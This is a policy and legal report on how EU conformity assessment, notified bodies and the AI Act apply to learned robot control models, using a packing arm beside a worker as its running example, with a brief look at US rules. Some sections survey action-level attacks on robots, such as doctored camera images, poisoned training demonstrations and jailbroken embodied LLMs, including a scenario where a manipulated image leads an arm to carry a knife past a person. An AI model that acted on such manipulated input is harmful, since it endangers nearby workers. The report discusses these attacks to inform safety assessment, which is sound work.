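# Conformity assessment for AI-enabled robots and whether it can certify safe actions

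## What it means to certify a robot's actions

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements before its manufacturer places it on the market. In the European Union, toys, drones, medical devices and machinery all go through it, and most robots are assessed as machinery. For decades, robots were fairly predictable because engineers wrote the program, chose the arm's path and usually kept people out of its reach. Many newer robots use a learned model to turn camera images and instructions in ordinary language into motion. These robots can do jobs that nobody programmed step by step, but their movements also depend on whatever reaches their cameras and microphones, and experiments show that a person can change what a robot does by manipulating those inputs.

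The central EU text is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency.

### From legal requirement to CE mark

EU product law separates binding aims from technical detail. The Machinery Regulation lists the binding aims, called essential requirements, in an annex. One requires an emergency stop to halt the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". The annex gives no stopping time or test method, since a press and a robot arm need different ones. Under other essential requirements, a machine must not start unexpectedly or drop a piece it is holding. The manufacturer determines which requirements apply through a risk assessment that covers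 the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. The regulation also requires the manufacturer to remove hazards by design first, then add protective measures against what remains, and only then warn the user.

Most of the technical detail comes from harmonised standards, which are written by three European organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI). A standard gains its legal effect once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer who follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that the machine is legally presumed to meet the essential requirements covered by that standard. A standard with no clause on learned models therefore creates no presumption about them. Standards are voluntary. According to the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guide for businesses, a manufacturer may rely on other specifications, including its own, but must then explain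 in more detail how the product complies.

The evidence goes into a technical file, which the manufacturer keeps for at least ten years. National authorities can demand the source code or programming logic in the file if they need it to check compliance. That power suits conventional software better than neural networks, because the European Union's regulation defines source code as something humans can read without ambiguity. A learned model's behaviour depends mostly on millions or billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read that way.

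Once the file is complete, the manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for compliance, and affixes the CE mark. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the product met the requirements when it went on the market. Buyers often mistake it for an official approval, but no central EU body grants it, as the European Union's *CE marking* guide points out. The statement covers the whole product, including bought-in parts, so a company that builds a robot around another firm's model is responsible for that model too.

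For many machines, the manufacturer does the whole conformity assessment itself. For certain categories, typically those with higher risks, the law requires a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated for third-party assessment. The notified body's four-digit number appears beside the CE mark. If there is no number, the manufacturer did the assessment itself. Whether a robot needs a notified body depends on its product category and, for some learned systems, on the job the model does.

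The term "certified" can be misleading when applied to robots. A robot assessed by its own manufacturer carries a declaration, not a certificate. Under EU product law, only notified bodies can issue certificates of compliance, and the European Union's guide warns of "voluntary certificates" that have no legal standing and may involve no product testing.

### The parts of an AI-enabled robot

Several pieces of software, often from different suppliers, turn a spoken request into the movement of a robot's arm. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in robots directed by a large language model. A perception module converts sound and images into data the language model can process. The language model, which runs in the cloud in many commercial systems, produces an abstract plan, such as walking forward one metre. An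 interface matches the plan to entries in a fixed list of skills. Smaller models and control algorithms then compute a trajectory for each skill and send commands to the motors.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model compresses much of that sequence into one network. It takes images and a language instruction and outputs robot movements. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) treats VLAs as a subclass of broadly trained robot models, which it divides into those that plan, those that output low-level movement, and those that do both. This distinction matters to an assessor because a planner leaves a written plan that another program can check before anything moves, while a VLA may leave none.

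*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA in which a visual encoder turns camera images into numerical features, a language model combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the movement. The model is a conditional probability, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\leq t}, l)$, which is the probability of action $a_t$ at time $t$, given everything observed so far ($o_{\leq t}$) and the instruction $l$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the learned weights. Many models predict a short run of future actions from a single observation, which makes motion smoother but replanning less frequent. Most learn by imitation, adjusting their weights until the movements in recorded human demonstrations become likely outputs. This training objective measures how closely the model matches the demonstrations and has no term for harm, so the model can learn to avoid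 people only from the demonstrations or from separate safety training.

An action policy is any learned model that chooses a robot's movements, whether or not it is a vision-language-action (VLA) model. The motion controller below it translates the chosen movement into commands for each motor. A conventional industrial installation also has a safety controller, separate from both, with its own sensors and its own means of stopping the machine.

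Traditional certification concentrates on the safety controller and the devices attached to it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), an engineering study from Siemens, divides this system into detection, evaluation and reaction stages. A light curtain or stop button detects the need to stop, a safety-rated industrial computer evaluates the signal, and a switching device cuts the power. Together they carry out a safety function, one whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Engineers calculate the function's PFHD, the average probability per hour that it fails dangerously, and use this and the circuit's design to derive a performance level from a to e, with e the highest. In a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop, the evaluation stage has a PFHD of 5 × 10⁻⁹, or about one dangerous failure in 200 million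 hours.

In the same study, the test robot had its own laser-based function for stopping in front of obstacles. Ding and colleagues left this function out of the certified argument because they had not established its performance level, its ability to detect its own faults or its independence from the rest of the robot. A component can therefore routinely help to prevent collisions without being counted in the safety calculation.

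The action policy is usually outside the boundary too, unless it performs a safety function itself. The essential requirements apply to the whole machine, including its control logic. But a PFHD describes how often a protective function fails, and an action policy can drive the arm towards a person even when the processor works and the network computes its output correctly. The classical argument is that if the stop works whatever the policy commands, nobody needs to show that its commands are safe.

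That argument is strongest for a machine bolted to the floor, which stops harmlessly when it loses power. A walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone, and Ding and colleagues conclude that established methods cannot yet certify that it will stop safely. Fixed arms are therefore the better case for studying the action policy, because there is already a certifiable way to stop them safely.

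*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper on AI systems with bodies, argues that current robot rules are poorly suited to highly autonomous, continuously learning machines, and recommends mandatory testing and certification. The recommendation does not specify which property the tests should establish.

### Safe text and safe movement

Evaluators test whether a chatbot's text is safe by sending it harmful requests and counting how often it refuses. A robot can pass such a test and still be dangerous, because its text is only an intermediate step towards physical action. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys 58 attack studies and 61 defence studies and identifies four stages at which things can go wrong: the model accepts a malicious intent, the plan deviates, the system generates an executable action, and the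 action has a physical consequence. It proposes measuring the plan and the final physical state separately, since some bad plans never lead to movement.

A robot can also act wrongly when its language model's text is correct. In tests of four commercial robots, Huang and colleagues recorded physical actions that no user had requested. Sometimes the language model had misread the user, and sometimes it had understood correctly but a later layer gave its output a different meaning. A reviewer who saw only the conversation could not have detected the second kind of error.

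Preventing injury depends on action-level safety, which means that the robot's movements, singly and in sequence, keep harm within accepted limits, even when someone manipulates its inputs. To be testable, these limits must be expressed as physical quantities. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang et al., 2025) takes its limits from ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work alongside people. While the robot uses a dangerous tool, the distance between the working end of its arm and any person must stay above a critical threshold, $\lVert x^{ee}_t - x^{human}_t \rVert > T_{critical}$. The speed of the arm's end, and of objects around it, must stay below set limits. The robot must not touch anything on a list of forbidden objects.

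They also insist that failing at a task is different from being dangerous. A robot that stalls or puts down the wrong box has failed but may not have hurt anyone. Much of the earlier research counted any malfunction as a safety problem, which makes its numbers hard to use in a safety case.

The main weakness of the three conditions as a full definition is that they apply to each instant separately. An arm could satisfy them at every instant and still injure someone, for example by carrying a hot pan slowly, at a proper distance from everyone, and leaving it where a worker will reach a minute later. Small deviations can also grow over a long task because, as Li and colleagues stress, an error at one step changes what the camera records at the next. The definition of action-level safety therefore has to cover sequences.

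### What counts as an action-level attack

An action-level attack is a manipulation of instructions, images, sensors or training data that changes a robot's physical actions. Tampering with a camera image counts if the robot's arm moves differently as a result. So does corrupting the demonstrations used to train its policy, even if this happened months before the robot went on sale. Provoking the robot into an offensive remark does not count if its movements stay the same.

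Security researchers often sort attacks by where the attacker gets in. Liu and colleagues list twelve possible entry points, from the model's supply chain to the motor commands. This complements sorting attacks by how they change the robot's action. Manufacturers can use the entry point to decide where to put a defence, and assessors can use the changed action to decide what to measure.

The literature uses "action-level" in different ways. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, reserve the term for series of commands that each look harmless but together cause harm. The broad definition includes such series among other cases. *ANNIE* distinguishes attacks that lead a language model to issue harmful instructions from attacks that change the robot's behaviour even though its instructions were benign. Both kinds change the robot's movement,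 so both are action-level attacks in the broad sense.

Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, but each study sets its own definition of that goal. So a rate of 50 per cent may mean that half the attempts brought the robot's arm too close to a person, or only that half made the robot fail its task.

### A packing arm beside a worker

For example, a robot arm might be bolted to a packing bench in a warehouse, where a worker standing next to it tells it what to put in each box. A VLA model takes input from a microphone and a camera above the bench and outputs short sequences of movement, which a motion controller carries out by driving the joints. A separate safety controller limits the arm's speed, slows or stops it when a scanner detects the worker too close, and cuts the power when someone presses the emergency stop. Most of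 the goods are soft or blunt, but some are kitchen knives and some arrive hot from a sealing machine.

The example runs a little ahead of industrial practice. Collaborative arms that work near people are spreading, and Kube and colleagues see demand for models that would let a factory switch them quickly between jobs. But when they scored 324 robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use, even the best met only a fraction. The individual scores are rough because a language model helped produce them, under conservative rules that the researchers checked against expert judgement. The overall finding that the products are immature is still probably right.

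Suppose the worker asks for a tea towel and the arm carries it past at the permitted speed. Later, because someone has manipulated the camera image, the arm picks up a knife instead and moves it along the same path at the same speed. The safety controller receives the same readings both times, because its sensors measure position and speed but don't identify the object in the gripper. Under the distance condition in *ANNIE*, the second movement can be a violation even when the first is not. A designer could prevent this by always assuming that the gripper holds a knife, but the arm would then slow or stop whenever the worker came near.

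Suppose the arm passes every required test in its conformity assessment. The stop function works, the arm stays within its speed limit, the scanner reacts at the right distance, and the technical file is complete. None of the tests manipulates the camera images or instructions that the action policy receives. What has the assessment shown about how the arm will move beside the worker?

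## Who must assess an AI-enabled robot under EU law

The company that builds the packing arm can do the whole conformity assessment itself. EU law does not require anyone outside the company to examine the action policy, even though that model controls how a knife moves past a worker. The arm is not in a category that requires a notified body, and the law does not treat anything its policy does as protective. The EU rearranged the AI-specific rules for machinery in July 2026, but this did not change the result for the packing arm.

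### The date of sale and the manufacturer

Directive 2006/42/EC governs the arm until 20 January 2027, when the European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces it. Annex IV of the directive lists machines that need stricter assessment, such as saws, presses and certain protective devices. It does not include industrial robots or machine learning, so the manufacturer can assess the arm without a third party. Dealers may continue selling arms that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market before the changeover, but the cut-off applies to each unit rather than each model, so an identical arm that first goes on sale in February 2027 must meet the new rules.

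Under the regulation, a manufacturer is any company that makes a machine, or has one made, and sells it under its own name. A warehouse operator that builds a packing station for its own use is also a manufacturer. A robot arm with no gripper and no task is "partly completed machinery", because it cannot yet perform a specific application. Its supplier signs a declaration of incorporation, and the integrator that adds the gripper, the camera and the VLA model assesses the finished station. An arm that needs only its application software uploaded already counts as a complete machine, so a seller cannot avoid the assessment by delivering the model later.

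The firm that trained the model usually does not have to carry out an assessment. The regulation covers software sold on its own only if it is a safety component, meaning that its supplier designed or intended it to fulfil a safety function.

Some robots fall outside machinery law. The regulation excludes machines built specially for military or police use, machines for temporary research use in laboratories, and household appliances that come under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. A domestic robot may therefore follow a different assessment route from an industrial robot that uses the same AI model.

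### Self-assessment or a notified body

The regulation's Annex I sorts the machines that need special treatment into two lists, Part A with six categories and Part B with nineteen. The manufacturer's choice of procedure depends on where the machine appears.

| Category of machine | Procedures open to the manufacturer | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Not in Annex I | Internal production control | Not involved |
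| Annex I, Part B | Internal production control if the design follows standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise type-examination, full quality assurance or unit verification | Needed unless such standards exist and the manufacturer follows them |
| Annex I, Part A | Type-examination, full quality assurance or unit verification | Always needed |

Under internal production control (module A, Annex VI), the manufacturer does its own assessment. The other procedures involve a notified body. In EU type-examination (module B, Annex VII), the body examines the design and issues a certificate, and the manufacturer then ensures that each unit matches the examined type (module C, Annex VIII). Under full quality assurance (module H, Annex IX), the body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. In unit verification (module G, Annex X), the body examines a single machine,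 which suits a one-off installation.

Industrial robots appear in neither part of Annex I, so the packing arm follows module A (internal production control). The manufacturer cannot choose a stricter procedure, because Article 25(4) provides that the manufacturer of an unlisted machine "shall apply" this one. Unlike the manufacturer of a Part B machine, it does not have to apply harmonised standards. It can pay a laboratory to test the arm's action policy, but only as a voluntary check. The first outsider with legal power over the arm may be a market surveillance authority, which can investigate a product on sale if it has reason to suspect a risk. The authority can order corrective action even when the product complies with the essential requirements.

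Parts of the station may have gone through a stricter assessment than the station itself. Part B includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons" and "logic units to ensure safety functions". These categories cover the arm's scanner and safety controller. If the integrator bought them as separate products, their makers had to follow complete harmonised standards or go to a notified body.

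The condition about standards matters more for learned components than for conventional ones. At the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the chairman of a standards committee asked whether manufacturers of Part B products would be exempt from third-party assessment if the standards came late. The Commission answered that the law allowed no such exemption. The draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) recorded that reviewers had nearly finished comparing around 670 existing standards with the new regulation. The Commission planned to attach restrictions to standards that do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. A manufacturer that relies on a restricted standard for a learned product in Part B will need a notified body for the requirements that the standard does not cover.

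### The two machine-learning categories

Items 5 and 6 of Part A are new and are the only entries in the regulation's lists of machines that refer to machine learning. Item 5 covers "safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" if they are "ensuring safety functions". Item 6 covers machinery with embedded systems that have the same kind of behaviour and also ensure safety functions, but "have not been placed independently on the market". It applies "in respect only of those systems". Which item applies depends on whether the system is sold separately. A learned person detector sold as a separate product falls under item 5, and one that a robot maker develops and builds into its own robot falls under item 6.

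Both items depend on the term "safety function". The European Union defines this as a function that serves a protective measure meant to eliminate or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. If the packing arm's policy fails, the arm may swing a blade towards someone, but the policy is there to pack boxes, which is not a protective measure. As the regulation is worded, an action policy that only moves the arm falls outside both items, however dangerous its mistakes.

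The policy ensures a safety function if the manufacturer relies on it to protect people. For example, the risk assessment might identify a carried knife as a hazard and name the policy's training to keep blades away from people as the measure against it. The manufacturer then needs a notified body if the model also counts as self-evolving. If the manufacturer instead programs the safety controller to assume that the gripper always holds a knife, the policy does not ensure a safety function and does not trigger this requirement.

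This arrangement sensibly encourages manufacturers to put protection into conventional systems that engineers know how to verify, but it also leaves the classification to the manufacturer's own risk assessment. A company that overlooks the knife, or relies on the policy without documenting that reliance, will conclude that it doesn't need a notified body. It would be breaking the essential requirements, but no independent reviewer would read its risk assessment before the arm goes on sale.

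Even when item 6 applies, the outside examination is narrow. Notified bodies agree on common practice in a coordination group and use its recommendations as general guidance. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) state that the notified body assesses only the embedded system, not the complete machine. So if the packing arm had a built-in learned camera for detecting people, a notified body would examine the camera's model but would not have to examine the VLA model that steers the arm. The body's four-digit number would still appear beside the CE mark on the machine, and a buyer could easily take it as evidence that someone independent had assessed how the robot moves.

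### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

Most learned models on the market are frozen, meaning their weights stop changing before the product goes on sale. The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and it is disputed whether a frozen model has any.

On the narrow reading, the term covers only models that continue to learn while in use. This is the more natural sense of the words, since a frozen model's weights do not change during use. The narrow reading also keeps "self-evolving" from being redundant. If every trained model were self-evolving, the regulation could have said only "using machine learning approaches".

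Two organisations that test products take the broad reading. According to Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025), the deciding factor is the capability a system acquired through learning, regardless of when the learning happened. The company reasons that regulators worry about unpredictable behaviour, and a frozen neural network can be unpredictable too. It explicitly includes models trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* gives a working definition that covers software that uses machine learning and operates on generalisations from data, whether the training takes place before or during operation. The institute acknowledges that no official definition exists.

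Both organisations have a commercial interest in this answer. The Danish institute sells the examinations that the broad reading makes compulsory, and Intertek (2025) announced in December that its German subsidiary had gained accreditation as a step towards becoming a notified body. Intertek's article refers to "expert interpretations" without naming a ruling or an official text.

Still, the structure of the regulation gives the broad reading some independent support. Article 6 lists grounds for placing a category with a serious inherent risk in Part A, including a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of new technologies. Both grounds apply to a frozen neural network as well as to one that keeps learning. Type-examination also fits frozen models better, because a notified body certifies a fixed design and the manufacturer promises that each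 unit will match it. That promise is hard to keep if the model keeps changing after delivery. If the narrow reading were right, the new categories would cover few products, and type-examination would suit those products badly.

For these reasons a manufacturer would be prudent to assume that frozen models are included, but the question remains open. The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, with a subgroup on AI-powered safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account by an Austrian-German compliance software firm, reported on 11 November 2026 that the expert group had endorsed four chapters, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI. The guide will not be binding, since the Commission told its expert group that binding interpretation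 is a matter for the Court of Justice.

The dispute matters more for some products than for others. A frozen camera model that detects people, sold as a separate safety component, falls under Part A on the broad reading and needs a notified body. On the narrow reading it falls under Part B as a device for detecting people, and its maker can avoid a notified body only by following standards that cover all the relevant requirements. In April 2025 the representative of the European standards organisations knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. Until standards cover all those requirements, the maker probably needs a notified body on either reading.

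The outcome is different for a robot maker that builds the same model into its own robot and never sells the model separately. On the broad reading, item 6 covers the robot, so a notified body must be involved. On the narrow reading, the robot is not on any list, and the maker alone assesses the learned system that decides when to stop for a person.

The packing arm's VLA model falls outside Part A as long as it ensures no safety function, because a model must meet both tests to be included.

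### The change of July 2026

A second law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), was due to add its own requirements. It sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, on subjects such as risk management, robustness and cybersecurity. Annex I lists the related EU product laws in two sections. For products under a Section A law, the AI Act's requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under a Section B law, almost none of them apply directly, and the EU has to write equivalent requirements into the product law instead.

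The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Only a few parts of the AI Act now apply to high-risk AI in machinery: the classification rule in Article 6(1), a provision that lets member states permit trials in real conditions, and the closing articles on amendments and review. Provisions on supervised test programmes will also apply once machinery law contains the high-risk requirements.

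To fill the gap, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, which are amendments it makes under a power granted by Parliament and the Council. These acts will add requirements for high-risk AI to the essential requirements in the Machinery Regulation. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must also ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028, the day the AI Act's own high-risk requirements start to apply to products that remain in Section A. Those requirements were due a year earlier, but the Omnibus postponed them for all product sectors, so machinery did not gain extra time by moving out of Section A.

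The argument for the move is that a robot maker would otherwise have had to satisfy two overlapping laws for one component. The recitals, which set out the legislators' reasons, cite the specific nature of the machinery sector, requests for simpler compliance from stakeholders in consultations, and late standards that had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The claim of overlap is easy to accept for documentation and quality management, but less so for the technical requirements, because another recital of the same regulation describes the AI Act as addressing risks inherent to AI, including unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack. That recital also says the Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them".

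EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, accepts in its analysis *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them. It points out that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain and how far they adapt the requirements to machines.

Some AI Act obligations will probably not carry over into the delegated acts. The list of articles that those acts must reflect omits Article 25, under which the supplier of a model and the provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. A robot maker that buys its model from a supplier will have to negotiate for these without that legal requirement. The list also omits Article 26, which requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the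 workplace. The Machinery Regulation addresses manufacturers and sellers, so a duty on employers would fit there awkwardly. People who work beside robots may therefore lose this protection, and the argument about overlapping technical rules does not address that loss.

Until 20 January 2027, the manufacturer of a robot with a learned safety function works under the old directive. From then until the delegated acts apply, the robot must meet the Machinery Regulation's existing essential requirements, including those for learned systems, and items 5 and 6 of Part A require a notified body to assess it. Once the delegated acts apply, the notified body also checks the requirements they add.

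During the middle period, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that follows them is presumed to conform to the corresponding requirements for machinery, until standards for AI in machinery arrive. This has helped little so far, because the AI Act's standards are late and the delegated acts do not yet spell out most of the corresponding requirements.

### Robots that the new requirements will miss

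The delegated acts will cover only AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. To be high-risk under that article, a system must be a product covered by one of the listed laws, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require third-party conformity assessment for the product.

The AI Act defines "safety component" more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of automation or convenience do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The packing arm's policy has no protective purpose, but it fits the failure test fairly well.

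The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) support this. They give examples of systems that have an ordinary purpose but can fail dangerously, such as one that times the closing of lift doors and one that aims agricultural spray. A failure can be a misclassification that leads to a hazardous control decision, and its cause can be an outside influence or a programming error. The guidelines do not mention deliberate manipulation in this passage, but a doctored camera image that makes the arm mistake a knife for a tea towel seems to fit the description.

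A manufacturer could argue that a failure of the policy endangers nobody because the arm's separate safety controller prevents any harm. The draft makes this argument possible, since it bases the assessment on what a failure would do in the particular product and excludes merely theoretical dangers. The argument is persuasive for an arm that handles only cushions, but weak for the packing arm, whose safety controller cannot distinguish a knife from a towel.

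But the manufacturer does not need this argument, because the arm does not meet the second condition. It is not listed in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, so no law requires third-party assessment. Its action policy is therefore not high-risk, whatever harm its failures might cause, and the delegated acts will not apply to it. This gap predates the Omnibus, since the same condition would have kept the packing arm out of the AI Act's high-risk class even if machinery had stayed in Section A.

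Together, the two conditions have the odd result that similar models can be classified differently because of the machines they control, regardless of what the models can do wrong. A learned model that steers a device for lifting people more than three metres is high-risk if its failure would endanger the passengers, because such devices are listed in Part B, while a similar model that passes knives to a packer is not high-risk. Part B consists mostly of saws, presses and other machines with a long record of accidents.

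Lawyers have argued mainly about whether the law "requires" third-party assessment of products in Part B, which a manufacturer may assess itself if it follows complete standards. The Commission's draft guidelines treat third-party assessment as required for the purpose of classification, because the obligation to follow standards is itself a form of enhanced scrutiny. *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, a note by the Irish law firm William Fry, reports that some companies had hoped for the opposite answer. The law firm Osborne Clarke calls the Commission's interpretation expansive and warns that it brings in more systems than a straightforward reading of the AI Act would suggest. The Omnibus does not expressly settle the point, but one of its recitals implies that a product can contain high-risk AI and still be self-assessed, which fits the Commission's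 view. Even the Commission's interpretation covers only products listed in Annex I.

It is also unclear whether the action policy is high-risk in a robot with a learned safety function under item 6. Such a robot needs a notified body, but only for the embedded safety system. One could argue that this makes the robot a product that requires third-party assessment, so that its action policy is high-risk too, or that the words "in respect only of those systems" confine the requirement to the person detector. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery recommends assessing only the embedded system, which fits the second view better. The draft guidelines do not discuss the case.

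The guidelines are still a draft, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) note that the draft explains existing obligations without creating new ones. It predates the Omnibus, although the new definition of a safety component closely follows the draft's wording on intended purpose. Consultation closed on 23 July. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by a compliance software company, the Commission intends to adopt the final text by the end of 2026.

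The Commission could close the gap for action policies without new legislation by Parliament and the Council. Article 6 of the Machinery Regulation lets it add categories to Annex I after weighing the probability and severity of harm. Robots that operate near people under the control of learned models could plausibly be added to Part A, since standards are lacking and risk assessment methods are uncertain.

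The Commission has to consider past accidents, close calls and market surveillance findings, including at least four years of accident data, but robots of this kind have hardly been on sale long enough to generate any. The data are poor even for older machines. A contractor that analysed them told the Commission's expert group in April 2026 that national figures were inconsistent and detail was limited. Participants in that meeting also wanted any additions to the list balanced by a review of which categories could be removed.

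### Surgical robots

Unlike the packing arm, a surgical robot is directly subject to the AI Act, because medical devices remain in Section A. Its risk class normally requires assessment by a notified body under the medical-device regulation, which satisfies the second condition of Article 6(1). A learned model that moves the instrument would satisfy the first, since its failure could injure the patient. From 2 August 2028, the manufacturer must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements as well as those of medical-device law.

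Under the European Union's amended rules, the notified body checks the AI requirements and the quality system as part of the medical-device procedure, so the two laws do not require separate examinations. A body designated only under medical-device law may do this for now if the authorities have already verified its independence and competence, but it must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The manufacturer also still has a right to information and technical access from its model supplier, which robot makers in the machinery sector will lack.

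A manufacturer that lawfully sells at least one unit of a surgical robot model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new AI requirements until it significantly changes the design. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law gives equal protection, and it may limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases. For some years, therefore, the rules for surgical and warehouse robots will differ most for newly designed models.

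### Who designates the notified bodies and checks their competence

Since January 2024, EU states have been able to designate notified bodies under the Machinery Regulation. A testing organisation applies to the authority in its own country, usually with a certificate from the national accreditation body, which has examined the organisation's staff, procedures and equipment. The Commission and the other states then have two weeks to object, or two months if the application relies on evidence other than a certificate. If there are later doubts about a body's competence, the Commission can investigate and ask the state to withdraw the designation.

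The European Union's requirements for these bodies are general. Staff need sound technical training and appropriate knowledge of the essential requirements and standards. Their pay must not depend on how many assessments they carry out or on the results. The body must not help design the products it assesses or do any work, particularly consultancy, that conflicts with its independence. This last rule is a practical concern in a small market. The Danish Technological Institute advertises both advice on designing AI safety systems and, through its certification body Dancert, the compulsory examination of such systems. It has to keep the two activities separate for the examination to count as independent.

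Few organisations appear to be ready to assess products in the machine-learning categories. European Accreditation's *Joint workshop with the European Commission on the Machinery Regulation*, which announces a May 2026 event, mentions "several" notified bodies in the Commission's database for the whole regulation. TÜV Rheinland's *New Machinery Regulation* (2025) announced that company's recognition in April 2025, and TÜV SÜD offers all three third-party procedures for products in Annex I. But bodies are designated for specific product categories, so one that can examine vehicle lifts is not automatically entitled to examine neural networks. The Danish institute describes itself as one of the few in Europe with approval for self-evolving safety functions. Demand may also have been low until now. In April 2025, the representative of the standards organisations told the European Commission's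 expert group that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems.

Accreditation bodies were still learning what to check in May 2026. A workshop that month for them and the designating authorities covered, among other subjects, how AI-powered safety functions affect the assessment of a notified body's competence. By then, states had been designating notified bodies for more than two years.

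In 2025 the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery recommended a more specific test. A body working on items 5 and 6 should meet four provisions of the AI Act on independence and competence, including a requirement to have staff who know the relevant types of AI, but it would not need full designation under the Act. The recommendation took its wording from Article 43(3) of the Act, which applies only to product laws in Section A. Machinery has been in Section B since 27 July 2026, so the recommendation no longer has a legal basis.

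The Omnibus also created a list of codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body may assess under the AI Act, with separate entries for image processing, generative models and agentic systems. The list has codes for toys, lifts and medical devices but none for machinery. Unless the Commission or the notified bodies replace the lost recommendation, the authorities will judge a body's ability to examine a learned safety function under the same general competence rules that apply to bodies examining other machinery, such as saws.

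## How other countries assess robots

A manufacturer that ships the packing arm to a warehouse in Ohio does not have to sign a declaration of conformity or affix a CE mark. The United States has no general federal approval for industrial machinery, so the arm can go on sale without a government decision. Federal safety law applies mainly in the workplace, where it binds the employer. China has a voluntary national robot certificate and a fast-growing set of robot standards. Its first national standards for humanoid robots are also voluntary.

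### The employer's duties in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal agency for workplace safety, has no standards specific to the robotics industry, according to its *Robotics* page. The warehouse operator must instead follow general workplace rules, such as those on guarding dangerous machine parts, noise and locking off the power before maintenance. These rules can require a fence or a lock, but they don't cover how the arm's movements depend on its camera images.

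For hazards without a specific rule, OSHA can use the General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A robot arm that swings a kitchen knife past a packer could well qualify. OSHA would have to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it, such as slowing the arm whenever it might be holding a blade. A case about a manipulated camera image would be harder to make, because published research on attacks against robots doesn't prove that warehouse operators recognise them as a hazard.

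OSHA's Technical Manual also has a chapter on industrial robots, with advice on risk assessment and separate considerations for manufacturers, integrators, operators and maintenance workers. The chapter is not a rule, but *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, by the law firm Orr & Reno, explains that the agency may rely on it when citing an employer under the rules on machine guarding or hazardous energy, or under the General Duty Clause. An employer who ignores the advice therefore takes a legal risk, even though no inspector checks the risk assessment before the robot starts work.

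The closest thing to a compulsory outside test covers electrical safety. Under OSHA's general rules, employers may normally use only electrical equipment that a recognised testing laboratory or another authority has approved, except for custom-made equipment that its maker has tested. This approval deals with dangers such as shock and fire, and no outside body has to examine the model that chooses the arm's movements.

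### Voluntary standards and product certificates

ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American national standard for industrial robot safety, provides much of the technical detail that OSHA's rules lack. The trade association that publishes it, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), says it is the US adoption of Parts 1 and 2 of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, and replaces a 2012 edition. A manufacturer that has already built its robot arm to ISO 10218 for the European market can therefore reuse much of its evidence in the US.

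Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper and the surrounding cell. Part 3 is for the company that uses the robot. ANSI, which oversees American national standards, says it covers safe operation and risk assessment. The Robot Report (2025), a trade publication, says Parts 1 and 2 were approved on 21 August 2025 and the complete 403-page text was released on 29 October. In the packing example, the robot maker would use Part 1, the integrator Part 2 and the warehouse Part 3.

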